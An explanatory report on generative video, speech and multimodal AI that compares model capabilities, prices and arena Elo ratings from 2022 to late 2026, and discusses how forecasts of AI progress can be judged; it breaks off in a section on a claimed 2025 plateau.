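# Generated video, AI speech and multimodal models: how progress is measured and how it compares with earlier forecasts

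## What does it mean for AI video and speech to beat expectations?

Text-to-video models generate a video clip from a written description and sometimes a starting image. According to Gizmodo, the first to catch the internet's attention was ModelScope, which a research division of the Chinese company Alibaba released in March 2023. Later that month a Reddit user gave it the prompt "Will Smith eating spaghetti" and posted 19 seconds of the results. Vice described a distorted likeness of the actor trying to bite pasta off forks and out of his own hands. The model could not produce sound or a scene that long. Mezha.Media reported that the user had joined ten two-second segments, and that two Will Smiths sometimes shared the frame. On 24 November 2026 the company Sand.ai launched MAGI-2. According to its announcement, *MAGI-2* (2026), the model generates up to 30 seconds of video in one go, at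 1080p and 25 frames a second, with dialogue, sound effects and music.

The clips that Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) evaluated in *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* had 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, or about a million pixels in all. A 30-second widescreen clip at MAGI-2's settings has 750 frames and about 1.6 billion pixels, some 1,500 times as many, though an upscaling step supplies part of that. Keeping a face, an object or a camera move consistent for a whole shot is a greater achievement than the increase in size. Retta (2026), in *How does AI video generation work?*, an explainer from the video company Runway, says this need for consistency is why video is harder to generate than a single image. Before MAGI-2 launched, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026), prompted it for a clip of an astronaut on a video call with a daughter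 on Earth. The astronaut's face, suit and badge stayed the same for 30 seconds, and a red sticker on the girl's forehead stayed in place through several changes of framing. This single example doesn't show how often the model does as well.

Whether such a change beat expectations depends on what people had expected, and by when. The same is true of progress in related abilities. Text-to-speech models read written text aloud, and transcription models turn speech into text. Speech-to-speech models answer spoken remarks in speech, so a person can hold a conversation with them. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, and many can answer questions about images, video and sound together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, treats video understanding separately from video generation. This separation is useful because a test of whether a model can explain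 a filmed lecture gives little information about whether it can produce one.

### From noise to video, from text to sound

Research on video generation has converged on diffusion models and a close relative called flow matching, according to a survey by Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026), *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing*. A diffusion model learns from real clips that have had noise added to them. In ModelScope's training, software first compressed each frame from 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 points, then added random noise to the compressed clip in up to 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the original remained. The network received the noisy clip with its caption and estimated the noise, and training adjusted the network to improve its estimates. To generate a video, the software starts from pure noise. In each of 50 rounds, the network uses the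 user's description to estimate the noise, and the software removes some of it. A decoder then turns the resulting compressed clip into frames. Because the network uses the description in every round, different descriptions produce different videos from the same starting noise. Diffusion models of this kind generate all the frames together, which makes them slow and rules out changes along the way, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*.

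A leading method for generating speech works much as a chatbot writes, by predicting a sequence of tokens. A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave, and the list is far too long to predict one measurement at a time. Speech models instead predict tokens, numbers that each stand for an entry in a learned catalogue of sound patterns. *TigerTTS* (2026) describes a system that represents one second of audio, or 16,000 measurements, with only 200 tokens. Software converts the text to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and tags it for emotion, speaking style and pauses. A language model then predicts the tokens, and further stages turn them into a sound wave. The system in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, by Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), cuts each second into 21.5 slices of ten tokens. A larger network predicts the first token of each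 slice, and a smaller one predicts the other nine. The system takes its voice from a sample recording and transcript, which is how such models clone voices that were not in their training data. Other systems predict a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time, and a separate program called a vocoder turns it into a sound wave.

Native audio, meaning sound that a model generates together with the picture, combines the problems of generating video and generating sound. Earlier systems usually made a silent video and then added sound, or started with the sound and fitted pictures to it. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *LTX-2* that neither order can work well, because lip movements depend on the speech and echoes depend on the room, so each stream needs information from the other. Their model removes noise from picture and sound in parallel, with connections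 between the two throughout, and uses 14 billion parameters for the picture and 5 billion for the sound. MAGI-2 instead processes text, video and sound in a single sequence. Sharma and colleagues observe that a mismatched picture and soundtrack seem broken to a viewer even when each is convincing on its own. A tester who scored the two separately would miss this fault.

### Forecast, measurement and rule

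Showing that AI video or speech has beaten expectations requires a forecast with a date, a measurement of what the systems could do by that date, and a rule for which measurements would make the forecast true.

Much of what people wrote about early AI video lacks at least one of these. In its article on the spaghetti clip, Vice predicted that text-to-video technology "will likely get increasingly realistic very soon". It did, but the prediction gives no date or level of realism, so it could not have been proved wrong. A stricter version, invented here for comparison, might be that by the end of 2026 a publicly available model will generate a 30-second clip with matching speech from one written description, and most viewers in a blind test will take the clip for a recording. This version has a date and a test, but it doesn't specify who picks the clips, how many viewers take part or whether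 failed attempts count.

Forecasters call the rules for judging whether a forecast came true its resolution criteria. A prediction market publishes them before trading starts because the traders' money depends on them. An expert who makes a prediction in an interview usually gives none, so later readers have to supply them. Those readers already know the outcome and may choose the interpretation that suits them.

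A test that finds an ability in November 2026 shows that the ability existed by then, but it may have existed for a year before anyone ran the test. Measured arrival dates are therefore the latest possible dates, and they tend to make progress look slower than it was. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance was not necessarily wrong just because it happened. Telling bad judgement from bad luck takes many forecasts by the same person or group. In a survey, "earlier than expected" usually means earlier than the median answer, and some respondents may have expected exactly what occurred.

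### One forecast, four verdicts

The connecting rule often determines whether AI beat a forecast. Suppose, with invented events and figures, that a forecaster wrote in January 2023: "By the end of 2026, AI will make 30-second product videos for online shops." In mid-2025 a lab showed a flawless product video, the best of several hundred attempts. Early in 2026 a company opened a similar tool to the public at €5 an attempt, and about one attempt in twelve produced a video that a shop could use. A freelancer charged €500 for the same job. By December 2026, 4% of online shops had published a video from such a tool.

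The forecast came true about eighteen months early if a single lab demonstration is enough, but it failed by a wide margin if the public must be able to get the same result reliably, say in nine out of ten attempts.

Cost is harder to judge because it depends on whether human labor is included. Twelve attempts cost €60, far below the freelancer's €500. But somebody has to write the prompts, watch the results and repair the best one. If that takes eleven hours at €50 an hour, the total is €610, making the freelancer cheaper. When a forecast says only that AI would be "cheaper than human work", we can't tell which total its author had in mind.

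Finally, whether an adoption forecast came true depends on how much adoption it predicted. If 4 per cent of shops use a tool, that is enough to fulfil a forecast that some shops would use it, but not a forecast that most would. So one observer can report that AI beat the forecast by a year and a half, and another that the forecast was far too optimistic, without either getting a fact wrong.

AI video products do not always pass through demonstration, reliability, low cost and adoption in that order. Low cost came well before reliability when the agency Genre.ai made an advertisement for less than $2,000 in 2025. *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agency had to generate 300 to 400 clips to get 15 worth keeping. List prices can also understate the cost of a usable clip, because users pay for failed attempts too. 智东西 gives MAGI-2's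 price as 0.5 yuan a second, about a tenth of what a leading competitor charges, so each attempt at a 30-second clip costs 15 yuan. If a user keeps one clip in ten, each usable clip costs 150 yuan, not counting anybody's time.

A product can also stop being available. OpenAI released its video model Sora 2, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, on 30 September 2025. According to a notice now above the announcement, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora product was no longer available from 26 April 2026. A forecast that the public would be able to use that product "in 2026" would therefore be correct if checked in March but wrong if checked in May, even though the technical demonstration remained valid.

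Forecasts about AI differ a good deal in which of these standards they use. The surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2023 used a low standard, counting a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Reading those answers as predictions about shops, studios or households overstates how optimistic the researchers were.

### Why a benchmark score rarely settles a forecast

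Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Forecasts more often estimate when AI will first complete a specified task, called a milestone. Benchmark results are percentages or ranks, and to get from a percentage to a date for a milestone, one must also assume how much of the task the benchmark covers.

Judging a forecast by a score on Video-MMMU, a benchmark of video understanding, can require large assumptions. The benchmark has 300 educational videos, averaging about eight and a half minutes. Stanford HAI describes three sets of questions for each video, which test whether a model can pick out details, understand the idea, and apply it to a new case. Human experts average 74.4%, so a model that scored 80% would beat them on this benchmark. Suppose a forecast had said that by 2026 AI would follow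 a university lecture as well as a student does. Treating the 80% score as proof of that forecast would mean assuming that hour-long lectures are no harder than eight-minute videos, and that answering set questions is equivalent to following a lecture. Both assumptions may be true, but the score is not evidence for either.

Rankings are even weaker evidence of whether AI video has beaten expectations. On the video arena run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, people choose between two models' clips for the same prompt without knowing which model made which, and their votes produce a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. MAGI-2's average rating across four tasks is 1150.3, while a smaller preview version from August 2026 had 998.5. By the usual Elo formula, viewers would prefer the newer model's clip about seven times in ten. The gap is evidence of progress between August and November,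 but it cannot show whether either model's clips would pass for recordings or whether a shop could use them, because two poor clips can differ as clearly as two good ones.

Another difficulty is saturation, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Scores can't show progress after that point, so a forecaster who follows only the old benchmark may conclude that the field has stalled. The opposite mistake is to assume that a high score means mastery of the task the benchmark represents. According to the same report, which describes the field as of early 2026, robots succeed at 89.4% of manipulation tasks in a software simulation but 12% of real household tasks. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure, but they would lead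 to opposite forecasts about housework.

Developers commonly judge a text-to-speech model by its word error rate, which measures whether the right words come through, and by how closely the voice resembles the one it copies. Cai and colleagues point out that a model can do well on both and still sound synthetic, since neither score reflects much about rhythm, timing or delivery. They had listeners compare systems that read the same sentence in the same voice, then used those judgements to train a separate program to rate how close a reading comes to a human one. Such comparisons are a much better test than an error rate for a forecast that AI would read a novel aloud as well as an actor, though they cover single sentences rather than a whole novel.

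Some forecasters avoid these problems by naming a specific benchmark result, such as a certain word error rate on a certain set of recordings by the end of a certain year. Anyone can check such a forecast quickly, but it no longer addresses what most people wanted to know, such as whether the transcript of a noisy meeting will be good enough to use.

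## What can generated video do now that it could not do in 2022?

Google published two text-to-video models in October 2022. Imagen Video generated clips of 5.3 seconds at 1280 by 768 pixels. Phenaki could generate videos of two minutes or more from a series of descriptions, but at only 128 by 128 pixels. Neither model produced sound or was available to the public. The *‘video generation’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists both among that year's papers, along with Make-A-Video and CogVideo.

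The size of the gain since then depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. MAGI-2's 30-second clips have about 1,500 times as many pixels as ModelScope's, but only about 12 times as many as Imagen Video's. ModelScope became the usual baseline because people could run it themselves, not because it was the best model.

The table gives developers' figures for the longest clip each model could generate in one go.

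| Model | Date | Longest single clip | Resolution | Native audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen Video | October 2022 | 5.3 s | 1280 × 768 | No |
| ModelScope | March 2023 | 2 s | 256 × 256 | No |
| Sora | February 2024 | 60 s (20 s in the product released that December) | 1080p | No |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 s | 720p | Yes |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | 10 s (25 s for top-tier subscribers from October) | 720p | Yes |
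| Runway Gen-4.5 | December 2025 | 10 s | 720p | Not at launch |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 15 s | 1080p | Yes |
| Seedance 2.0 | February 2026 | 15 s | 720p | Yes |
| Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | 10 s | 720p | Yes |
| MAGI-2 Preview | August 2026 | 10 s | 1080p after upscaling | Yes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 s | 720p, or up to 4K after upscaling | Yes |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 30 s | 1080p after upscaling | Yes |

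### Length and resolution

The maximum clip length among models available to the public has risen from 2 seconds to 30 in under four years, though most recent models stop between 10 and 15. OpenAI showed one-minute Sora clips in February 2024, longer than those of any later model in the table, but they were a laboratory demonstration. The product released ten months later was limited to 20 seconds. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) put the standard length at 15 to 30 seconds in mid-November.

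Individual developers have moved faster than the field as a whole. Sand.ai's *MAGI 2 preview* of August 2026 generated only 10-second clips. Three months later, according to *MAGI-2*, users could choose any length from 4 to 30 seconds.

Resolution has become harder to interpret because many systems now generate video at low resolution and then enlarge it. Google's highest settings for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash work this way, as does MAGI-2's 1080p. The enlarging software adds plausible detail that the main model never generated. Imagen Video did something similar in 2022, passing a tiny video through a chain of further models. A "4K" label gives only the resolution of the final file, so two 4K clips can differ considerably in how much detail the main model generated.

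### Sound, consistency and control

Native audio, meaning sound generated along with the video, went from rare to standard in eighteen months, which few other features have done. Google's Veo 3 had it in May 2025, and Sora 2 followed four months later. By November 2026, gen-ai.news called it "a baseline expectation".

Consistency has clearly improved too, but the evidence developers offer is mostly clips they chose themselves. Runway (2025) said that in Gen-4.5 strands of hair and fabric weave stay coherent during motion. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026) describes a Google demonstration that turned one photograph of a fashion model and product pictures of three outfits into a continuous 15-second shot. The person turned all the way around, and their identity and the cut of each garment stayed the same.

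Keeping a character the same across a cut is harder than within one shot, since the camera position, lighting and visible side of the face can all change at once. Before 2026, the usual method was to generate each shot separately and hope the faces matched. MAGI-2 can generate several shots together, such as a wide view of two people meeting followed by a close-up of one face, so information about the face is available throughout. The user can specify the timing of each cut in a prompt of up to 20,000 characters.

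Users can now also control what appears in a video by supplying reference material. ModelScope took only a written description, which cannot specify a particular face or product label exactly. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three videos and three audio files, according to Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0*. MAGI-2 raised the total from 15 files to 20 and lets the user assign a purpose to each, such as one image for the character, another for the setting, and a recording for the voice. The number of files accepted has risen steadily, but it is a poor guide to how faithfully a model follows them.

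Recent systems can edit one part of an existing video and leave most of the rest alone. Runway's first public model, Gen-1, could already restyle users' videos in 2023, but its edits affected the whole picture. With Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a user can ask for a new background, then different lighting, then a different aspect ratio, without starting again each time. 智东西 asked MAGI-2 to alter only the girl on the screen in its astronaut clip and keep the scene and camera work unchanged. In one of Sand.ai's own examples, MAGI-2 turned the mouse pointer in a screen recording into an eraser that rubbed out the word "Preview".

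Companies withhold some editing features as a matter of policy. When Google released the first Omni model in May 2026, it held back editing for speech and other audio. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the company was still testing how to offer this responsibly. The model may already have been able to edit audio, so a forecaster who judged the technology by the product's features could have underestimated it.

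### Speed and price

Video generation could be slow. fal, a company that runs models for customers, offered MAGI-1, Sand.ai's model of April 2025. Its listing, *MAGI-1 Text to Video*, gives a waiting time of about nine minutes for a four-second clip, or 135 seconds for each second of video. The price was $0.20 per second of video with the standard 16 rounds of noise removal, twice that with 32 rounds, and four times that with 64.

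Each round takes computing time, so cutting the number of rounds is one of the most direct ways to make video generation cheaper and faster. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to produce in a few rounds what a slower "teacher" model produces in many. The title of a 2025 paper, *TurboDiffusion*, claims a speed-up of 100 to 200 times.

Google's prices for generated video fell over sixteen months. Veo 3 cost developers $0.75 a second with sound when they got access in July 2025. Google Cloud listed the first Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 a second, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a further 30% cut, to about $0.07 at 720p. Part of this fall reflects a change of product, because Veo was Google's premium line and the Flash models are its cheaper ones.

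Higher resolutions still cost more. According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), which takes its figures from Google's price list, a second of video costs $0.023 at 360p, $0.104 at 1080p and $0.209 at 4K. Users can save money by making drafts at low resolution and enlarging only the version they like. Ten 15-second drafts cost about $3.45 at 360p and about $31 at 4K.

MAGI-2 has a list price of 0.5 yuan (about seven US cents) a second at 1080p, a third less than Google charges for that resolution. 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) puts MAGI-2's price at a tenth of that of Seedance 2.5, a rival model from ByteDance, whereas 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) puts it at less than a sixth. These figures imply that Seedance 2.5 costs 5 yuan and more than 3 yuan a second, respectively, so they may be based on different price lists. At launch, Sand.ai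 gave selected business partners priority for direct access, while individuals had to use another company's service.

### What changed inside the models

ModelScope compressed each frame separately, shrinking it eightfold in width and height. Newer systems also compress time. MAGI-1 shrinks video eightfold in width and height and fourfold in time, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1* (2025), so the compressed video has one position for every 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 pixels of the original. A 30-second clip at 720p and 24 frames a second has about 664 million pixels but only 2.6 million compressed positions, each of which holds several numbers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Video Generation Models* that compression makes fine details of timing less accessible, so motion is harder to control precisely.

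The network that removes the noise has also changed. Early video diffusion models used a U-Net, which repeatedly shrinks the picture to capture its overall layout and then expands it to restore detail. It relies largely on filters that each process a small area. Li and colleagues report that diffusion transformers have since become the dominant design. A transformer divides the compressed video into small blocks and uses a mechanism called attention to relate each block to all the others. When the model generates a woman's face in the last second of a video, it can therefore draw directly on the blocks that show her face in the first second. Transformers also keep improving as developers make them larger, which gave companies a reason to spend more on them.

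MAGI-2 is an extreme case of that growth, with 480 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) compared with ModelScope's 1.7 billion. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing network picks a few specialized parts of the model to process each piece of the video. Only about 28 billion parameters are active at a time, so running the model takes far less computing than its full size suggests. *MAGI-2* also reports about three times as much training data as the August preview had, and new training after the main run. Sand.ai changed the size, data and training together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from size.

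The other main change, besides the joint generation of sound and picture, is training on human preferences. In its main training, a video model learns to imitate a vast collection of videos, many of them badly lit or dull, so a good imitation may not be a clip that anybody wants. Developers therefore show people pairs of clips made from the same prompt and ask which is better. They use those choices to train a second model to predict viewers' preferences, then adjust the video model so that its clips score higher. Li and colleagues warn that the aims of this training can conflict. Rewarding stability may discourage expressive movement, because a nearly motionless face is easy to keep consistent. The scoring model may also have biases, which the video model then learns to satisfy.

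### Why a single clip still lasts seconds

Attention requires much more computation for long videos than for short ones. If a transformer compares every block of a video with every other, a 30-second clip needs 36 times as many comparisons as a 5-second one. Developers can reduce that number by restricting which blocks the model compares.

Li and colleagues note that small errors in single frames can also accumulate into faults that never appear in a short clip, such as a face that slowly turns into somebody else's. Suppose each five-second stretch has a 90% chance of being free of serious faults, independently of the others. A 30-second clip then has only a 53% chance of being free of them. A user who generates all 30 seconds at once, and retries until the clip is good, would pay for about 56 seconds of video on average. Generating six five-second clips separately, and redoing only the faulty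 ones, would reduce that to about 33 seconds. The 90% is invented, but similar arithmetic applies wherever a single fault can spoil a whole clip.

Scene extension gets around the limit on clip length by having the model continue a clip from where it ended. How well this works depends on how much of the earlier footage the model can use. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, previous models used only the final second, so a character who left the frame two seconds before the end might return in a different coat. Version 1.1 uses up to 10 seconds. Version 1.2 can extend a clip by 3 to 10 seconds at a time, up to a total of 30 seconds.

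Companies also limit clip length for commercial reasons. Google's Nicole Brichtova called the first Omni model's 10-second cap "a decision based on a desire to get it into more hands" (Digital Applied, 2026). A company has a limited number of chips, so shorter clips let it serve more customers. Demand for longer clips may also be weaker than it seems, because most shots in a modern film last only a few seconds, and users can join AI clips just as editors join shots.

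### Video that responds while it runs

Separate research aims to produce video that a person can steer as it plays. These systems are often called world models because they predict how a scene will change in response to an action. The term is used loosely, and ComfyUI Wiki applies it to MAGI-1, which generates video chunk by chunk but does not let users move around in the scene.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, shown in August 2025, turned a written description into a landscape that a user could explore at 720p and 24 frames a second. The scene stayed consistent for several minutes. That frame rate leaves the model about 42 milliseconds for each frame. The model cannot work on the whole video at once, as an ordinary diffusion model does, because later frames depend on choices the user has not yet made. Instead, it has to generate each frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest command.

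Genie 3 could run for minutes at a time, while Veo 3 stopped at eight seconds, because a system that generates frame by frame can limit how many earlier frames it uses. The computation needed for each new frame then does not grow with the length of the session. However, the system cannot repair earlier frames, and anything outside its memory may change. If a user turns away from a house and comes back much later, the house may have a different door. Useful measures for these systems are therefore how long a place stays the same while out of sight, the frame rate, and the delay after each command. Clip length, the headline figure for ordinary video models, matters less.

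By late 2026 companies were applying the approach to robotics and self-driving vehicles, and to live events and creative work. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, described in gen-ai.news' *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026), lets developers of robots and self-driving vehicles send the model an action and receive a video of the likely result, so a robot can practise without breaking anything. Its value depends on whether objects in the video behave like real ones. Orbis, from the little-known company Visko, is aimed at live events and creative work. According to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026), it generates a continuous 4K stream and accepts new prompts while running, but independent assessments of its picture quality had yet to appear. MAGI-1 needed nine minutes to generate four seconds of video, so real-time generation is one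 of the largest improvements in speed of the period.

### The spaghetti comparison

In a well-known joke that began in 2023, users ask each major new video model for a clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti and post the result beside the original. The prompt is harder than it sounds because it calls for a recognizable face, hands that hold a fork properly, and soft strands that bend, tangle and disappear into a mouth. Once models could generate sound, the prompt also exposed a new kind of fault. In a widely shared Veo 3 version from May 2025, the actor looked convincing but the pasta sounded crunchy.

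The spaghetti test has serious weaknesses as a measurement. It is a single prompt with no scoring rule, and people who post the clips rarely mention how many attempts they discarded. The original video was a montage of two-second pieces, so generating one continuous shot is a different task. Because the prompt is famous, developers can check their models against it before release, and the many spaghetti clips now online may end up in training data. Some services refuse to depict real people, so their models can't be included in the comparison.

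The labels on such comparisons can also be wrong. In February 2024 Smith posted a parody that placed the 2023 clip above real footage of himself stuffing noodles into his mouth with his hands, and the real footage was labeled as a new AI version.

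## How do blind votes rank video models, and can the ratings show progress over time?

Arenas rank models by viewers' blind choices between pairs of clips. Unlike the spaghetti test, they use many prompts and a scoring rule. Developers of video models mostly cite two arenas, one run by Artificial Analysis and the other by Arena, a public voting site formerly called LMArena.

### One vote at Artificial Analysis

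Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set of 1,000 prompts for text-to-video models with sound. Each prompt belongs to one of ten uses, such as advertising or architecture, and tests one of ten capabilities, such as physics, camera control or lip sync. For each vote, software picks one of the combinations of use and capability with equal probability, then draws a random prompt from it. Lip sync in an architecture video therefore counts as much as lip sync in a film scene, though customers probably ask for it less often.

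Each model generates ten seconds of widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames a second, or uses the closest settings it supports. The company does not enlarge low-resolution clips. It adjusts every soundtrack to the same loudness, so that no model wins by being louder, and randomly chooses which clip appears on the left and which on the right.

The evaluator, who is asked to wear headphones, switches between the two clips at full size. Short hints explain what the prompt is meant to test. The evaluator can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. About one pair in five is a quality check with an answer that viewers strongly agree on. If an evaluator fails these checks, the company throws out all the votes from that session. The company screens its evaluators in advance and ignores votes from the public.

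### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each video model a strength, *s*. The chance that a viewer prefers model A's video to model B's is A's share of their combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. The fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter, whereas a chess player's Elo rating changes after each game.

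The company then converts strengths to the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a model's strength by ten. The chance of a preference becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. In spring 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had a rating of 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the standard version of Kling 3.0 had 1,087. The 124-point gap makes the exponent −124/400 = −0.31. 10^−0.31 is about 0.49, and 1/(1 + 0.49) is about 0.67, so viewers should prefer Seedance to Kling about 67% of the time.

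This rating model assumes that one number can describe how good a video model is. If A leads B by 124 points and B leads C by 124, it predicts that A will beat C 81% of the time. Viewers may not be so consistent. They might prefer A to B for its faces, B to C for its scenery, and C to A for its sound, and no set of ratings can reproduce that cycle. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes separate rankings for each use and capability. According to a company announcement carried by 中华网's *Agnes Video 3.0 Preview登顶Artificial Analysis文生视频榜单* (2026), the model that led the overall text-to-video ranking on 9 December 2026 came first in only four of the ten uses.

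Ratings also have margins of error. For closely matched models, chance alone gives a margin of roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an autumn 2026 ranking of models that animate a starting image, MiniMax H3 had 4,209 votes, which gives a margin of about 10 points. The published margin is 16 because it also includes uncertainty about the other models' ratings. The top seven models were within 19 points of each other, too close to rank reliably. Separating two models 2 points apart would take more than 100,000 votes on each.

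*K-Sort Arena* (2024) proposes showing viewers several clips at once to get more information from each vote. A viewer who ranks four clips has in effect compared six pairs. In the paper's experiments, the ranking settled 16.3 times faster than with the usual Elo method.

### Arena's public votes

Members of the public vote in Arena's rankings, and in January 2026 they were still generating videos and voting on the chat service Discord. By 1 December 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video models. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1,541 points, 27 more than the previous version, so viewers should prefer the newer version 54% of the time. In Arena's May ranking, the margins of error for the top twelve models ranged from 7 to 14 points. With margins of that size, the 27-point lead is probably real, but the 3-point gap between second and third place means little.

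The table compares eight models that appear in both companies' rankings. The tasks differ, so the columns need not agree.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound, autumn 2026 (95% interval) | Arena, text-to-video, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1,140 (1,124–1,156) | 1,456 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 (1,121–1,155) | 1,487 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,132 (1,115–1,149) | 1,514 |
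| Wan 3.0 | 1,127 (1,111–1,143) | 1,476 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 (1,103–1,139) | 1,480 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,067 (1,050–1,084) | 1,487 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 1,042 (1,025–1,059) | 1,428 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,028 (1,011–1,045) | 1,364 |

Artificial Analysis and Arena have also ranked models differently on the same task. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 came first in text-to-video at Artificial Analysis but fourth at Arena, 9 points behind Google's Veo 3.1. In spring 2026, Arena ranked Seedance 2.0 above Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0, while Artificial Analysis ranked HappyHorse higher in three of four categories, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Different voters and prompts could explain this without either ranking being wrong. Developers may also learn what a particular arena's voters like, and Stanford HAI cites research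 suggesting that a high place on Arena's leaderboards may partly reflect how well a model has been adapted to the platform.

### Why ratings from different dates cannot be subtracted

In December 2025, Runway announced that Gen-4.5 led Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking with 1,247 points. Almost a year later, MAGI-2 tied for first place in image-to-video with 1,163 (Faisal, 2026, *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*). The 84-point difference doesn't show that the best video models got worse, because the two ratings are for different tasks.

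Ratings are hard to compare over time partly because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so Artificial Analysis gives one model a fixed rating and measures the rest from there. In spring 2026 this anchor was Seedance 1.5 Pro, at 1,000 points, and Kling 3.0 Pro had 1,093. In version 2.1 of the text-to-video ranking, Kling 3.0 Pro is the anchor, at 1,000. *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026), from another site, LLM Stats, rated Kling 3.0 at 2,031 points in June 2026.

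Subtracting 93 from the old ratings would correct for the new anchor, but not for the changes in voters, prompts and competitors. Gen-4.5 had no sound at launch and competed on silent video. Artificial Analysis counted public votes in its silent rankings until the end of 2025, and a press release from Kling AI (2025) described the Artificial Analysis arena as a ranking "via public voting". Version 2.1 counts only votes from Artificial Analysis's own evaluators, on a set of prompts introduced with version 2. It also dropped some models and changed the statistical method.

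These changes do not affect all models equally. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 lost 44 points, HappyHorse 1.1 lost 45 and Seedance 2.0 lost 70 between Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from around August 2026, and version 1.1 that autumn. The older ranking used Seedance at 720p and the newer one may have used a higher resolution, so entries with the same name may not be the same product.

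Artificial Analysis also retires prompts that no longer distinguish between models. If every leading model can show a dog running along a beach, the company replaces that prompt with a harder one. This keeps the ranking useful to customers choosing between today's models, but it removes the tasks on which progress has been greatest.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison over time needs old and new models in the same pool, a fixed set of prompts, and viewers who choose directly between the old and new models' videos. Storing clips would let viewers keep comparing a discontinued model, such as Sora 2, with newer ones. The 151.8-point difference between MAGI-2 and its August preview meets more of these conditions than most claims of progress, because both averages come from version 2.1 of the same four rankings.

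An old and a new ranking can be roughly compared even when only one model appears in both. In spring 2026, Agnes-Video-V2.0 was rated 206 points below Kling 3.0 Pro, which means viewers would have preferred it to Kling about 23% of the time. In December, Agnes Video 3.0 Preview was rated 178 points above Kling, so viewers would have preferred it about 74% of the time. The Agnes models clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the prompts changed between the two rankings.

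Direct votes between old and new models measure progress less precisely as the gap in quality grows. In May 2026, Arena's leader was rated 450 points above the lowest-rated model, Genmo's Mochi 1, which implies that voters would prefer the leader 93% of the time. A 600-point gap would imply 97%. Telling 93% from 97% takes many votes, and careless voting can hide the difference, so an arena also needs models from the years in between.

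### Did video quality level off in late 2025?

In *There is no God Tier video model*, the investor Justine Moore (October 2025) argued that "progress on video models is beginning to plateau", at least on public benchmarks. OpenAI's new Sora 2, for example, ranked below Google's older Veo 3 on LMArena. Moore thought video had become so realistic that there was little left to improve, and expected viewers to choose by taste and developers to specialize.

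Arena is well suited to testing this claim because it kept the late-2025 models in its pool. The table tracks the leader and OpenAI's best entry, listed as Sora 2 Pro in the December 2026 ranking. The last column uses the Elo formula.

| Date | Leader | OpenAI's best entry | Viewers preferring the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 1,383 ± 14 | 1,356 ± 17 | 54% |
| 27 January 2026 | 1,370 ± 14 | 1,370 ± 11 | 50% |
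| 6 March 2026 | 1,381 ± 16 | 1,367 ± 9 | 52% |
| 12 May 2026 | 1,457 ± 9 | 1,368 ± 8 | 63% |
| 1 December 2026 | 1,541 | 1,368 | 73% |

Moore's starting evidence was weak. Google led OpenAI in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), but their margins of error overlapped, and the two companies were level in Arena's late January ranking. On Artificial Analysis, Kling 2.5 Turbo had overtaken Veo 3 almost three weeks before Moore's article appeared.

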